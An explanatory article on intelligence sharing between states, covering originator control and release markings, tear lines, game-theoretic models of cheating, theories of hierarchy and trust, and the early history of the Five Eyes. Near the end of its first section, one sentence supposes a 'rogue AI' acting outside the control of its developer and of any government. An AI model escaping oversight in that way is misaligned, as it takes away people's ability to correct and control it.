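# Intelligence sharing among allies and rivals, from the Five Eyes to cooperation between adversaries

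## What intelligence sharing is and how deep it can go

In intelligence sharing, one state deliberately gives another secret information or access to its collection of such information. Nearly every government does some of it, but the deepest known arrangement, the Five Eyes, includes only the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. States share much less with most other countries. They share rarely and in small amounts with rivals, meaning states they treat as security competitors or adversaries, even if they trade or hold talks with them.

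### Basic terms

For the purposes of sharing, intelligence is secret information. In the Oxford Research Group interview *Intelligence Sharing* (2018), the political scientist James Igoe Walsh pointed out that it involves two kinds of secrecy. The target hides the facts, as North Korea does, in Walsh's example, by putting nuclear material underground. The state that collects the facts then hides how it found them, because a target that knows will take countermeasures.

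Sources and methods are the people, devices and techniques that produce intelligence. A clerk who copies documents in a foreign ministry is a source, and tapping a cable is a method. A shared report can expose either. For example, an accurate account of a meeting that six people attended suggests that one of them is the source.

Raw intelligence is material as it was collected, such as a recording of a phone call in a foreign language. The Belfer Center's *Intelligence Basics* describes an intelligence cycle that starts with policymakers' priorities, includes translating, evaluating and interpreting the raw material, and ends with a product for those policymakers. That product is finished intelligence, such as a two-page assessment that the caller's government will probably test a missile within a month.

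Signals intelligence comes from intercepted signals, such as phone calls and emails. In *What is Intelligence?*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, also includes other electronic signals, such as a radar's emissions or the data a missile transmits in flight.

Liaison is the working relationship between two states' intelligence services. Drawing on interviews with US and allied officials, Byman (2025) writes in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing With Allies and Partners* that liaison is useful partly because some partners have people in countries such as Iran, where American officials cannot go. For example, a CIA officer might regularly meet such a partner's service to hear what its people learned in Tehran.

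### Originator control and release markings

A state that hands over a report loses physical control of it. Originator control, also called the third-party rule, is meant to make up for that by requiring the recipient to get the supplier's consent before passing the intelligence on or acting on it.

The American version, which governs how US agencies treat one another's reports, is unusually well documented. Its marking, ORCON, goes back to a directive that took effect in October 1975. Under ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, the guidance on originator control, it works like this:

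1. The originating agency marks a report ORCON. It needs a specific reason, for instance that the text would let a reader identify a source whom the target could then shut down, or that a foreign government made the marking a condition of supplying the material.
2. The recipient may circulate the report inside its own organization. To send it further, it files a request that names every proposed reader and use and explains why the new reader needs it.
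3. The originator reviews the request within three days and generally decides within seven, or within 24 hours if someone has to act at once. A refusal must come with written reasons.
4. The recipient can appeal, in the last resort to the director of national intelligence.

Recipients also need permission before they take any investigative, operational or legal action based on the report, including arresting suspects in a plot it describes.

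The first three steps have rough equivalents between two governments, but the fourth does not, because nobody has authority over both. If the recipient breaks the rule, the supplier can do little more than complain and share less next time. In the Oxford Research Group interview, Walsh gives the example of Donald Trump's White House meeting with Russian officials, where Trump passed on intelligence that Israel had given to the United States.

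Release markings do a different job: they tell whoever holds a document which foreigners may see it. US rules separate "disclosure", which means showing or telling a foreign official something without leaving a copy, from "release", which means handing over a copy to keep. ODNI sets out four markings in its companion guidance on release, also titled *Application of Dissemination Controls*:

- NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") bars every foreign government from the information, in any form, unless the originating agency consents. It is the most restrictive of the four.
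- REL TO, followed by a list of countries, means that the originator has approved release to those countries and to no others.
- DISPLAY ONLY, also followed by a list, lets officials of those countries look at the information but not keep it.
- RELIDO leaves the decision to a designated disclosure official.

Each classified paragraph in a classified analytic report carries its own marking, and the line at the top of the page takes the most restrictive one, so a single NOFORN paragraph bars foreign release of the whole report. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016) also requires NOFORN for foreign government material that arrives without a release marking, unless the originating agency or the source country has approved its release. A paragraph of French intelligence without a release marking can therefore prevent the United States from sharing an assessment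 with Britain.

### One intercepted message, from collection to a partner

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence for the United States, intercepts a phone call by the ambassador of Elbonia. SIDtoday's *Write Right* (2006), a column in an internal NSA newsletter, used this fictional country as an example, and the rest of the story here is invented too. The ambassador tells the foreign ministry that a freighter carrying missile parts for North Korea will sail from Elbonia on Thursday, and names the American broker who chartered it. The United States wants Japan to watch for the ship.

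The recording is raw intelligence. A linguist translates it and an analyst works out what it means. At one time, hardly anyone outside NSA would have seen any of this before a formal report was published. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to another SIDtoday article, analysts at other US agencies routinely joined in before that point, once NSA had minimized (removed or masked) the identities of Americans and of the other Five Eyes partners.

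The analyst then drafts a report, replacing the broker's name with "a US person" unless readers need the name to understand the intelligence. Under the agency's procedure, as described in NSA (2017), a senior analyst must review any draft containing information about Americans before it goes out, so that the decision does not rest with one person.

The body of the report identifies the ambassador, the phone call and the date. Anyone in Elbonia who read it would know that NSA was listening, and the ambassador would stop using that phone. The analyst marks these paragraphs TOP SECRET and NOFORN, so if the report ended there, Japan would get nothing.

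The tear line comes below them. The name comes from paper reports, whose lower part a reader could tear off and pass on. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a September 2012 directive, describes a tear line as a portion that gives the substance of a more sensitive report without identifying sources, methods or other operational details. Here it might read, "A freighter carrying missile parts for North Korea will sail from Elbonia on Thursday," and be marked SECRET//REL TO USA, JPN. The analyst has left out the ambassador, the phone call, the date and the broker. If another country's service had supplied the ship's name on condition that it not be passed on, the analyst would leave that out as well.

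The analyst may leave material out, but the facts and judgments in the tear line have to be consistent with the full report. The SIDtoday column adds that nobody should approve a tear line for release to the country whose communications it came from, because that is likely to annoy that country. Most NSA writers could sanitize a report down to SECRET, sometimes to CONFIDENTIAL, but had no authority to make it unclassified.

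A disclosure official then decides whether Japan may have the report. Under ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, release must bring the United States an identifiable benefit, which can be information of similar value in return. The official also needs some confidence that Japan will not pass the report to anyone else without approval, will protect it about as well as the United States does, and will use it only for the stated purpose. The United States does not ordinarily share intelligence about the recipient country itself, in this case Japan.

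If the answer is yes, the official can put new markings on the copy before it leaves the US government. ODNI says this is to protect American intelligence relationships, presumably so that one partner cannot tell from the markings who else received the report.

Tokyo receives only one sentence. Nobody there can tell whether it rests on a phone call, a satellite photograph or dockside gossip, or whether the ambassador was repeating a rumour. The cuts that protect the source also make it impossible for the reader to judge it. ODNI's rules reduce this problem a little by requiring an agency that changes its view of the source's credibility to tell those who received the tear line.

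A NOFORN marking can bar even the closest allies from receiving intelligence on a subject. In a directive dated 20 July 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, applied it to all information about the Russian–Ukrainian peace negotiations, according to a CBS News report summarized in Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025). The other Five Eyes governments could receive only information about the talks that was already public. The order did not cover operational military intelligence, including what the United States gave Ukraine for its defence.

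Officials also use the marking out of caution. Byman found that penalties for sharing too much are far harsher than those for sharing too little, which makes NOFORN the safe choice. One US official told him that the country has "information security policies and information sharing exceptions to these policies". ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* instructs agencies to keep restrictive markings to the minimum necessary, but an analyst who fears for their career will probably pay more attention to the penalties.

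### The depths of sharing

States can share intelligence at very different depths, which this section divides into six levels, from deepest to shallowest. At every level, the giver takes some risk and the receiver has to accept something without proof.

Partners who pool their collection divide the work of gathering intelligence and open much of the raw material to one another. Each giver exposes its methods as well as its results to several governments at once, so a single leaker in any of them can do enormous damage. Receivers need comparatively little faith in any one item, because their own analysts can check the original, for example by listening to a recording. But they have to trust that nothing important is missing from the pool, and some things certainly are. Under a draft NSA briefing for a programme called Sentry Eagle, people admitted to the secret could tell foreign partners,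 including the Five Eyes, only specific facts cleared for them. A 2014 NSA classification guide for records from 1945 to 1967 protects any sign that the agency had targeted a Five Eyes partner's own communications. Such evidence stays secret for 75 years, counted from the end of the partnership if that comes later, because exposure could cause "irreparable damage".

In a routine exchange of reports, a state gives its partner finished intelligence under a standing agreement and keeps the raw material. One report may reveal little, but a few hundred on the same subject can show a careful reader where the supplier has access, and that reader may be a spy inside the partner's service. Walsh recalled that in the early Cold War American officials had this fear about West Germany because they suspected its government and services were full of Eastern bloc agents. The receiver sees conclusions without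 the evidence behind them, so it has to trust that the supplier reported accurately and withheld nothing that contradicted them.

In case-by-case exchange, as in the Japanese example, officials weigh each item separately instead of maintaining a regular flow. This is closer to the American default than the Five Eyes arrangement is, because US policy is to share for a specific purpose and generally for a limited time. The giver mainly worries about misuse, for instance that the recipient will arrest someone whose name was supplied for surveillance, or do something worse. The receiver has to consider why the giver shared this item and why it did so now. Governments often share with the United States to win concessions or influence its decisions, as Walsh told the Oxford Research Group, and a true report can still mislead if the supplier chose it for its effect.

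A police alert is a request to police in other countries to look out for a wanted person or a stolen passport. Countries with bad relations can still exchange alerts because these contain an identity and an accusation, but rarely anything that would expose a secret source. The sender's main risk is tipping off the suspect. The receiver must believe that the accusation concerns a real crime and that the wanted person is not simply a dissident.

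Intelligence sharing can also consist of a single warning about a bomb plot, with a date and perhaps a city. US agencies have a duty to warn the intended victims of certain threats, including foreigners, and ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* provides a separate route for urgent cases. The sender of a short warning may risk as much as in a far larger exchange, because often only a handful of plotters know the details that make it useful (who, where and when). When the recipient is a rival, the sender may have to assume that the secret will get out. In exceptional cases, US rules let officials share with a government whose safeguards are probably inadequate if the expected benefit outweighs the damage from a likely compromise. The recipient has to trust both the facts and the sender's good intentions, often without a history of reliable reports.

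Deconfliction is the shallowest form of intelligence sharing. Two forces exchange just enough information to avoid colliding, without operating together, as the American and Russian militaries did over Syria. Each side tells the other where and when some of its aircraft will fly, and risks that the other will use this information to track them or pass it to the people they are about to bomb. Neither side has to trust the other much, because a radar operator can check within minutes whether the aircraft are where the other side said they would be.

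The receiver gets less information at each successive depth, but does not always need less faith. It needs the least at the first and last depths, where it can check for itself, and probably the most when it gets a lone warning from a government it distrusts.

That partly explains why sharing drops so sharply outside alliances. A rival fails nearly every test that a disclosure official applies, and has good reason to doubt whatever it receives. Yet Walsh also noted that many countries with poorly aligned interests have shared intelligence anyway, and that services around the world stepped up their exchanges on terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments with agents in places where the United States had few could now ask for arms, economic support or silence about human rights abuses in return. A common threat can therefore make states more willing to share and more demanding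 about the terms. It is much less clear whether any threat, even one as general as a rogue AI (a system acting outside the control of its developer and of any government), could lead rivals such as the United States and China to show each other what they otherwise hide.

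## Why states share secrets, and why partners cheat

No intelligence service can collect everything its government wants to know. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA needed intelligence on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, and it got some by trading information from its technical collection with partners who had local expertise (Tuinier, Brocades Zaalberg and Rietjens, *The Social Ties that Bind*, 2022).

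Such trades leave both sides exposed, and researchers disagree about what keeps partners honest. Some point to the terms of the bargain, some to one partner supervising the other, and some to trust. A simple repeated game makes the three easier to compare, because each affects a different quantity in the game.

### Liaison as barter

In *Foreign Intelligence Liaison*, the intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims (2006) treats liaison as barter. In the simplest deals, states trade intelligence for intelligence, but Sims is more concerned with complex deals, in which one side offers political or military favours in return for intelligence. Britain, for instance, kept sharing intelligence with the United States after the Second World War partly because it hoped for American help with atomic weapons, according to Walsh (2007) in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*.

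An intelligence service often shares secrets because it expects something in return later, though the partners don't agree on how much. Tuinier and colleagues think many, if not most, sharing arrangements work this way.

Walsh describes intelligence as a good whose quality the buyer cannot check. A service that buys a finished assessment cannot test the sources behind it the way a refinery can test a sample of crude oil before paying for the cargo. The seller also cannot see what the buyer does with the report.

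Partners who share intelligence can easily defect, or cheat. A supplier can invent or alter a report, exaggerate how good its source is, or withhold information that might lead the recipient to act against the supplier's interests. A recipient can pass the report to a third country, or lose it to a spy in its own ranks. Partners can also cause this kind of damage without meaning to. Between 2000 and 2002, one source's fabricated claims about Iraqi biological weapons reached American decision-makers through German services that the United States had good reason to consider reliable.

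The more useful a partner's intelligence is, the more harm the partner can do by ceasing to provide it. Walsh gives the example of two states watching the same country, one specializing in reconnaissance images and the other running agents inside the government. Together they learn more than either could alone for the same money. But if the first state points its cameras elsewhere, the second may know what the target's leaders intend without knowing how many missiles they are building. Sims therefore advises the United States to keep investing in its own satellites and human sources, so that it depends less on partners. She also wants officials to distinguish between sharing secret assessments and sharing the sources themselves, which are more valuable and easier to lose.

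Even close partners sometimes lie to each other. In a study that Walsh reviewed in *Article Review 152* (2021), Melinda Haas and Keren Yarhi-Milo examined four cases in which a state had to decide what to tell a friendly state about its military plans. They concluded that a state is most likely to lie when it needs the partner's forces, expects it can persuade the partner to use them, and would suffer little if the partner found out. In their account, Israel built up its forces in 2011 and 2012 to convince the United States that it was about to attack Iran's nuclear programme alone. It hoped that the Americans would join in, but they did not.

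Walsh points out that public complaints, which drive buyers away from a dishonest seller in ordinary commerce, work badly for secrets. A state that publicly accuses its partner of passing on a report has to reveal something about the report, and often the victim never learns it was cheated.

### A repeated game

Suppose that two states exchange intelligence every month, and that each month each of them either shares honestly or cheats. There are four possible payoffs:

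- T is what a state gets by cheating while its partner shares.
- R is what each gets when both share.
- P is what each gets when neither shares.
- S is what a state gets by sharing while its partner cheats.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does best when it cheats and its partner cooperates. Mutual cooperation is next best, followed by mutual cheating, and a state does worst when it cooperates and its partner cheats. If the two states meet only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

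Repetition can change the result. Let w be the weight that a state puts on the future, so that a payoff of 1 next month is worth w today, where w lies between 0 and 1. Assume that each state shares until the other cheats and then never shares again. A state that always shares gets R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A state that cheats gets T once and P every month after that, or T + wP/(1 − w). Sharing is at least as good as cheating when

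w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numbers in this table are illustrative. Nobody has measured such payoffs.

| | T | R | P | S | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | (5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = 0.25 |
| Rivals | 6 | 2 | 1 | −4 | (6 − 2)/(6 − 1) = 0.8 |

The weight covers both patience and the chance that the relationship will still exist next month. Perfectly patient allies could keep sharing even with a 70% chance each month that the arrangement would end. Rivals would start cheating once that chance rose above 20%, and a coming election or a dispute over an island might raise it that far.

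A state that cheats while its partner shares honestly gains more when the two are rivals than when they are allies, because it can use what it learns against the partner, for example by shutting down a source that a report has exposed. For the same reason, the honest partner ends up much worse off. Rivals also gain less than allies when both sides share honestly, partly because they have fewer targets in common and remove more from what they hand over.

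R also falls because a rival worries about relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with the other side. A report that helps China catch a terrorist cell may also show Chinese analysts how American collection works, and an American official may count that as a loss. If we start with the allies' payoffs and each state subtracts half of what the other receives, R falls from 4 to 2 and P from 1 to 0.5, while T stays at 5 because the victim of cheating gets nothing. The weight needed rises from 0.25 to 0.67, although the intelligence is as useful as before.

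A common danger has the opposite effect, because it makes the rivals worse off if they don't share. If P for the rivals falls from 1 to −2, the weight they need drops from 0.8 to 0.5. However, this depends on each side believing the other would stop sharing while the danger lasted. If stopping would be reckless, the threat to stop is not very convincing, and cheating becomes safer.

Real partners should probably be more forgiving than the states in this game, because an honest mistake can look like cheating. If the United States had applied the rule strictly, the fabricated Iraqi reports would have ended its cooperation with Germany. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games, Tuinier and colleagues recommend a "somewhat forgiving" version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. They also warn against constantly comparing one's gains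 with the partner's. This is sensible advice for allies, but may be too much to ask of states planning for a possible war with each other.

### Hierarchy: watching the partner

So far, the game assumes that a state always notices when its partner cheats. Suppose instead that it discovers each instance only with probability q, and that the cheat continues until then. The weight needed becomes

(T − R)/[(T − R) + q(R − P)].

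Secrecy alone can make allies behave like rivals. If the allies in the table discover only one in twelve instances of cheating, they need a weight of 0.8, the same as rivals who discover every instance.

Sharing is easier when the recipient can verify the intelligence. In *National Responses to Transnational Terrorism*, Jensen (2012) modelled two countries that face the same terrorists and decide separately how much to spend on defence. If each can share verifiable intelligence, full sharing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by changing its behaviour alone. But proof usually means showing the original recording or identifying the source, which most suppliers want to avoid.

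Walsh's answer is hierarchy, in which a dominant state directs or oversees part of its partner's intelligence work. He borrows the idea from economists who ask why companies sometimes bring a supplier in-house instead of signing a contract with it. He expects states to do something similar when both would gain a lot from sharing, cheating would do great harm, and supervision is manageable. The dominant state gets the right to interpret the agreement, inspect the partner and punish it for cheating. The junior state gives up some independence in return for money, protection or intelligence it could not otherwise get.

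West Germany is Walsh's clearest case. Reinhard Gehlen had run German army intelligence on the eastern front, and after the war he and other former officers rebuilt their organization under American supervision. Its staff questioned refugees from Eastern Europe, ran agents there and manned listening posts. The Americans badly needed this intelligence, but they feared Eastern bloc spies and worried that German politicians might desert the West in exchange for reunification.

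The CIA kept control of the Gehlen Organization even after the Federal Republic was founded in 1949. It placed its own officers in every department, received all the organization's reports and insisted on learning the names of its staff, which caused a good deal of friction. The CIA also paid many of the bills, while American army counterintelligence secretly watched the organization from outside. This arrangement lasted until shortly after West Germany joined NATO in 1955. James Critchfield, the CIA officer sent to assess the organization, later wrote that its intelligence on the Soviet bloc was at least as good as anything the Western powers produced, and that Gehlen would have found the CIA much easier to work with if the two sides had trusted each other from the start.

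Walsh accepts that the occupation of West Germany made control easier for the United States, but he argues that the Americans did not simply give orders. They paid for listening posts, let the Germans build a service of their own and eventually stopped insisting on thorough checks for war criminals, none of which, in his view, they would have needed to do if they were merely imposing their will. This argument is only partly convincing, because an occupier may also find it convenient to pay for cooperation.

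South Vietnam is a better test. Walsh (2008), in *Intelligence Sharing for Counter-Insurgency*, describes two allies that wanted to defeat the insurgents but still had reasons to deceive each other. A South Vietnamese commander might distort a report to hide how badly his troops were fighting, and the Americans might withhold intelligence that they expected corrupt officials to sell. American advisers inside South Vietnamese agencies could see what those agencies were doing. American money came with accounting requirements that revealed more, and Washington could threaten to cut it off. Walsh's main point is that the balance of power hardly changed during the period he studied, while American interest in hierarchy rose and fell with the expected gains and the risk of cheating. If hierarchy simply followed from power, that interest should have stayed roughly constant.

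The British case is less convincing. Walsh finds hierarchy in the UKUSA agreement, the basis of the Five Eyes, because the United States paid more of the costs, stationed staff at British sites and could see most of the raw signals intelligence. But he also counts common security procedures and limits on circulating reports as signs of hierarchy, although these rules bound the Americans too and look more like terms between equals. The agreement was still secret when he wrote, so he had to infer much of its content from an earlier wartime agreement.

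Walsh extended the argument in a 2010 book. *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, Webb's (2010) review of the book in a CIA journal, reports that its four hypotheses received mixed support. During the Cold War, the United States formed no close intelligence relationship with France because it doubted France's reliability and the value of what France could offer. It shared only modestly with Colombia, where American interest in fighting drug cartels came and went. Webb accepts that money and training can win over reluctant partners, but he doubts that the richer state always dominates. If Washington urgently needs intelligence that only one or two services can supply, those services can set the terms.

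Tuinier and colleagues give examples of junior partners that accepted funding and kept their independence. The Dutch domestic security service took considerable CIA funding in the early Cold War but flatly refused some American requests. Ethiopia's service had considerable leverage over the United States between 2000 and 2010. Supervising a partner also takes up staff who could be working against an enemy.

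The most direct test of Walsh's hierarchy theory is Bock's *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation* (2012). Bock compared British military intelligence cooperation with the Soviet Union and with the United States during the Second World War, measuring how often the two sides met when they had the chance and how detailed their exchanges were. Neither case gave the theory much support. Both largely supported a rival explanation, that democracies share more deeply with governments they recognize as fellow democracies. But Britain and the United States had so much else in common that two cases cannot show that democracy made the difference.

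Hierarchy seems to best explain how a strong state gets intelligence from a weaker one that it needs but does not trust. It is of very little use to two powerful rivals. China would not allow CIA officers in every department of its Ministry of State Security, and the United States would not accept the reverse.

Walsh mentions two precautions that need no hierarchy. Partners can share intelligence only on subjects where their interests coincide, and they can specify in advance exactly what they will hand over. The United States and China exchanged signals intelligence about the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and *United States Foreign Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service report, refers to liaison with American adversaries on particular issues of mutual concern.

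### Trust and shared identity

One state has to share first, and to do so it must have some belief that its partner will not cheat immediately. It compares the gains from a long exchange with the loss, P − S, if the partner cheats. Suppose both pairs of states in the table put a weight of 0.9 on the future and always notice cheating. An ally should then begin if it sees at least a 4% chance that its partner will reciprocate, whereas a rival needs a 50% chance.

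Tuinier and colleagues define trust as accepting vulnerability because of positive expectations about a partner. They stress that it involves interpretation and a "leap of faith", not just a probability. They argue that partners who relied on calculation alone would get little done, since nobody can work out the value of every report or keep a full record of who owes what.

In their account, trust has three sources. The first is a reputation for ability. Germany worked closely with Finnish codebreakers up to and during the Second World War because it thought highly of them, but cooperated much less with the Italians, whom German officers considered unfit for serious codebreaking. The second is integrity, meaning adherence to the profession's rules, such as originator control. The third is benevolence, or goodwill towards a partner, which comes more easily between people who see themselves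 as part of the same group.

Common working methods can help create such a group. Adam Svendsen, whose *Connecting Intelligence and Theory* (2009) argued for linking the study of liaison to theories of international relations, has noticed "something close to international standardization" among intelligence services. Vucetic and Ben Jaffel put more weight on shared workplaces in *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (2026). They write that staff from different countries who work together build, test and repair trust over time, and develop loyalties to a common mission that do not always match their political leaders' priorities.

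The most detailed evidence comes from European Union intelligence, where no dominant state supervises the others. For *The social ties that bind*, Tuinier (2025) interviewed 47 senior practitioners from 15 of the 27 member states. They had a poor opinion of the EU's intelligence bodies. Their own services had no formal obligation to share and often got little back when they did. Tuinier attributes their sharing mainly to goodwill and personal relationships between officers. He had not expected goodwill to matter more than reputation or professional standards.

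But trust may be a result of sharing rather than its cause. Two services that have exchanged accurate reports for twenty years will say that they trust each other. If the reports sustain the relationship, trust adds nothing to the explanation. The case of the Gehlen Organization suggests that services can even begin sharing a great deal without trust.

Tuinier replies that trust and cooperation work like a ratchet. Officers start with small favours, and each success makes them willing to risk a little more. Maximator, a European signals intelligence alliance, offers some support for the idea that trust can come before cooperation. Tuinier and colleagues report that admission depended on close personal ties as well as codebreaking skill, and that members became less restrictive with one another over time.

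The ratchet is plausible but hard to disprove, because it fits both cases where trust comes first and cases where it comes later. Tuinier acknowledges that his interviews cannot establish cause and effect. A service that gives intelligence without an immediate return may also do so because it expects to need a favour next year.

### When something goes wrong

It is easier to tell the theories apart when a relationship comes under strain. They make roughly these predictions:

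| | A partner leaks | The common threat fades | A leader changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barter | The victim holds back what the partner cannot protect, but continues trades that still pay | Sharing shrinks with its value | Little changes unless the new leader changes the terms |
| Hierarchy | The dominant state inspects more closely or cuts funding | The dominant state stops paying for supervision | Junior partners hedge if the new leader exploits their dependence |
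| Trust | The reaction depends on whether the partner seems unlucky, careless or disloyal | Sharing outlasts the threat, at least for a while | Staff carry on as before |

Leaks have often done less damage than one might expect. The United States kept sharing intelligence with Britain when Soviet spies were discovered there after the Second World War. Walsh attributes this partly to shared interests and partly to the Americans' knowledge that they had Soviet spies too. When the Canadian prime minister told President Truman about espionage in Britain and Canada, Truman said that it "would not be surprising" and that there must be similar penetration in the United States. A Soviet agent in London might also steal much the same secrets as one in Washington, so the additional loss was smaller than it would have been from an agent in West Germany. All of this is consistent with sharing as barter,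 but someone who thinks sharing depends on trust could say that the Americans considered the British unlucky rather than disloyal.

In 2013 it emerged that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had broken into the systems of the Belgian telecommunications company Belgacom. This spying on a partner tested the relationship much as a leak would. Belgium's oversight committee said it was no longer clear which services were friendly. The country's military intelligence service still wanted to cooperate because it thought isolation would be worse. Its wish to keep sharing after trust had fallen is hard to reconcile with the view that trust is indispensable.

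There is less evidence about what happens to sharing when a threat fades. Colombia fits the barter theory, since American sharing followed American interest in the drug war. Tuinier and colleagues see the seventy-year survival of the British-American partnership as a sign that shared identity matters. But those two countries always had common threats. Terrorism and then concern about China followed the Soviet Union, so nobody knows how long they would have kept sharing without a common enemy.

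Donald Trump's second term is a test of what happens to intelligence sharing when a leader changes. Vucetic and Ben Jaffel describe an American threat to expel Canada from the Five Eyes and a reported British decision to withhold intelligence on the Caribbean, but say that the agencies have continued to cooperate daily. Just Security also reports no collapse, but raises the question of whether European partners are beginning to hedge systematically against a president who uses intelligence as leverage. Trust theorists would expect staff to keep working together. Hedging would fit Walsh's theory, in which junior partners accept their position only if the dominant state convinces them that it will not exploit it.

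In 2010, just after WikiLeaks published large numbers of classified American documents, Webb suggested a way to reconcile these findings. He agreed with intelligence officers that trust matters more in the field, but thought shared interests matter more between nations. That seems about right, because officers who trust each other can pass on a warning in an hour instead of a week, but their governments decide whether they may talk at all.

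None of these theories has been thoroughly tested, because successful sharing usually stays secret. Bock complained that most earlier research described individual cases and made little use of theory. Walsh could study the Gehlen Organization closely only because the United States had declassified its files during an investigation of American links with war criminals. Tuinier needed a year and a half to find and interview his 47 practitioners. He could not record the interviews, and because he promised anonymity, nobody else can check them with the interviewees. They all volunteered, so they may well have been more enthusiastic about cooperation than their colleagues. Failures are easier to study, which probably makes sharing look more dangerous than it is. The fabricated Iraqi reports became famous because a war followed, while accurate reports shared between the same services got no such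 attention.

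## How the Five Eyes works

The early years of the Five Eyes are unusually well documented. In 2010 NSA and GCHQ, its British counterpart, declassified many of the agreements and working papers that the two countries drew up between 1940 and 1956. The fullest public account of recent years is *International Partnerships* (2023), by Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament. The committee took evidence from the heads of the intelligence agencies until November 2021, but the published text has many redactions.

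### From wartime codebreaking to UKUSA

In 1940 the U.S. Army's codebreakers wanted a full exchange with the British, while the Navy's were willing to swap intercepted messages but not codebreaking methods. In January 1941, almost a year before the United States entered the war, a joint Army and Navy team took Japanese codes and cipher equipment to Britain. The equipment included a copy of the Japanese cipher machine known as Purple, according to ClearanceJobs.

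At first, each service made its own arrangements. The *U. S. Navy Department Agreement with the Admiralty* (1942) contains British proposals to divide the work against Japan and Germany. One was that Britain would give up naval codebreaking at Kilindini in Kenya and keep only a unit there to read messages using solutions from elsewhere. In 1943 the US Army made an agreement with the Government Code and Cypher School, GCHQ's predecessor. Historians usually call it BRUSA. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* lists two papers from June 1943, one on "special intelligence" and one on communications intelligence in general, and further agreements from 1944 on German and Japanese projects.

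Officials also used the name BRUSA at first for the peacetime agreement of 5 March 1946, now known as UKUSA. The draft that the two sides had approved the previous November survives as NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945). The 1946 agreement replaced separate wartime deals with a single one between two boards, each representing its country's foreign ministry and armed services.

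Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not parties to the agreement, but the draft did not treat them as outsiders. The United States could deal with Canada directly after hearing Britain's views, but it could approach Australia or New Zealand only through Britain or with Britain's approval. All three had to follow the same rules as Britain on security and on dealings with other countries.

Canada is usually said to have joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, but the latter two were deeply involved before then. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a file of texts and revisions that runs to October 1956, contains an earlier annex on the Defence Signals Branch in Melbourne, which Britain, Australia and New Zealand staffed jointly. The centre belonged to the Australian defence department, but GCHQ controlled its technical work. NSA exchanged intercepted messages and finished reports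 directly with Melbourne on tasks that NSA considered suitable, and GCHQ had to notify NSA before giving the centre a new task. Canada's centre in Ottawa, by contrast, was purely national.

### What the partners exchange

The main clauses hardly changed between the 1945 draft and the 1956 revision. They cover six kinds of product:

- intercepted messages, or "traffic"
- foreign code books and communications equipment
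- traffic analysis, which means working out from call signs, frequencies and timing who is talking to whom
- codebreaking
- decrypted and translated messages
- information about how foreign communications are organized.

The partners exchange all of this unless one asks to exclude something and the other agrees. The rule for methods and techniques is looser. Either side can withhold a method without the other's agreement, but it must notify the other and describe the method well enough to convey its significance. The withholding side judges whether its description is adequate. This clause depends heavily on honesty, because a partner can't object if it doesn't know that something is being withheld.

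The UKUSA texts from 1945 and 1956 define foreign communications to exclude those of the United States and the Commonwealth, so the partners' own messages fall outside the exchange. That is not quite a promise never to intercept them, although Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* described UKUSA as a deal not to spy on one another. The head of SIS, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was more direct than the texts, telling the parliamentary committee that "we do not spy on Five Eyes countries".

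Appendices from February 1946, in NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), explain how the exchange was supposed to work from day to day. If a British station intercepted an enciphered message, the procedure was roughly this:

1. The station wrote the message down in a standard layout, preferably on a typewriter, so that analysts in either country could use it. The two sides had already told each other what their stations were covering, and the Americans kept a catalogue of all known radio transmissions in the world to help coordinate the work.
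2. London sent a copy to Washington without waiting for a request. Some classes of message went by radio, and the partners agreed to keep their teletype channels full to capacity. Britain did not have to reveal how it had obtained the message.
3. Codebreakers in both countries could attack the cipher. They kept each other informed of their methods and progress, and even of how many people they had working on each phase.
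4. Whichever side translated the message sent the translation to the other, even if it knew that the other was producing the same thing.
5. The producer added a codeword. CREAM meant intelligence from decrypted messages, which was top secret, while IVORY meant the results of traffic analysis, which were only secret.

Normally, only "indoctrinated" people, whom officials had vetted and told about the source, could read CREAM or IVORY material. Each government kept a complete list of its own readers and told the other roughly how many there were in each department. Readers had to stay silent for life unless officially released, even if the secret appeared in a newspaper. In wartime, a commander who wanted to attack a target found through codebreaking first had to send reconnaissance or arrange another deception where practicable, so that the enemy would not suspect its codes had been broken.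 The partners also agreed not to give intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially unless both consented.

These rules gave each government some say in how the other ran its offices. Both governments needed this because a careless clerk in London could now cause the United States to lose a source.

The early Five Eyes texts describe a less tidy arrangement than the division of the world that the partners are often thought to have made. In a 1955 appendix on codebreaking, released by NSA, the partners called the one-sided allocation of major tasks "undesirable and impracticable" as a main principle. They preferred to eliminate duplication case by case, and they continued to exchange nearly all raw traffic regardless of who had agreed to work on it. This presumably made it easier for one side to take over a target if the other dropped it.

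Each side also posted a senior liaison officer to the other's capital. Liaison staff normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the host's agencies that produced communications intelligence, except areas containing material that the host did not exchange. Specialists could also join the host's agency temporarily, under a chain of command that the two directors had agreed on.

### How closely they work now

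The partnership has expanded to cover every kind of intelligence, and so has the presumption that members will share it. The head of SIS, traditionally the most reticent of the British agencies, told the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament that its default was to share as much as it could with the other four members. Members can still act alone, work in smaller groups or withhold intelligence for national reasons.

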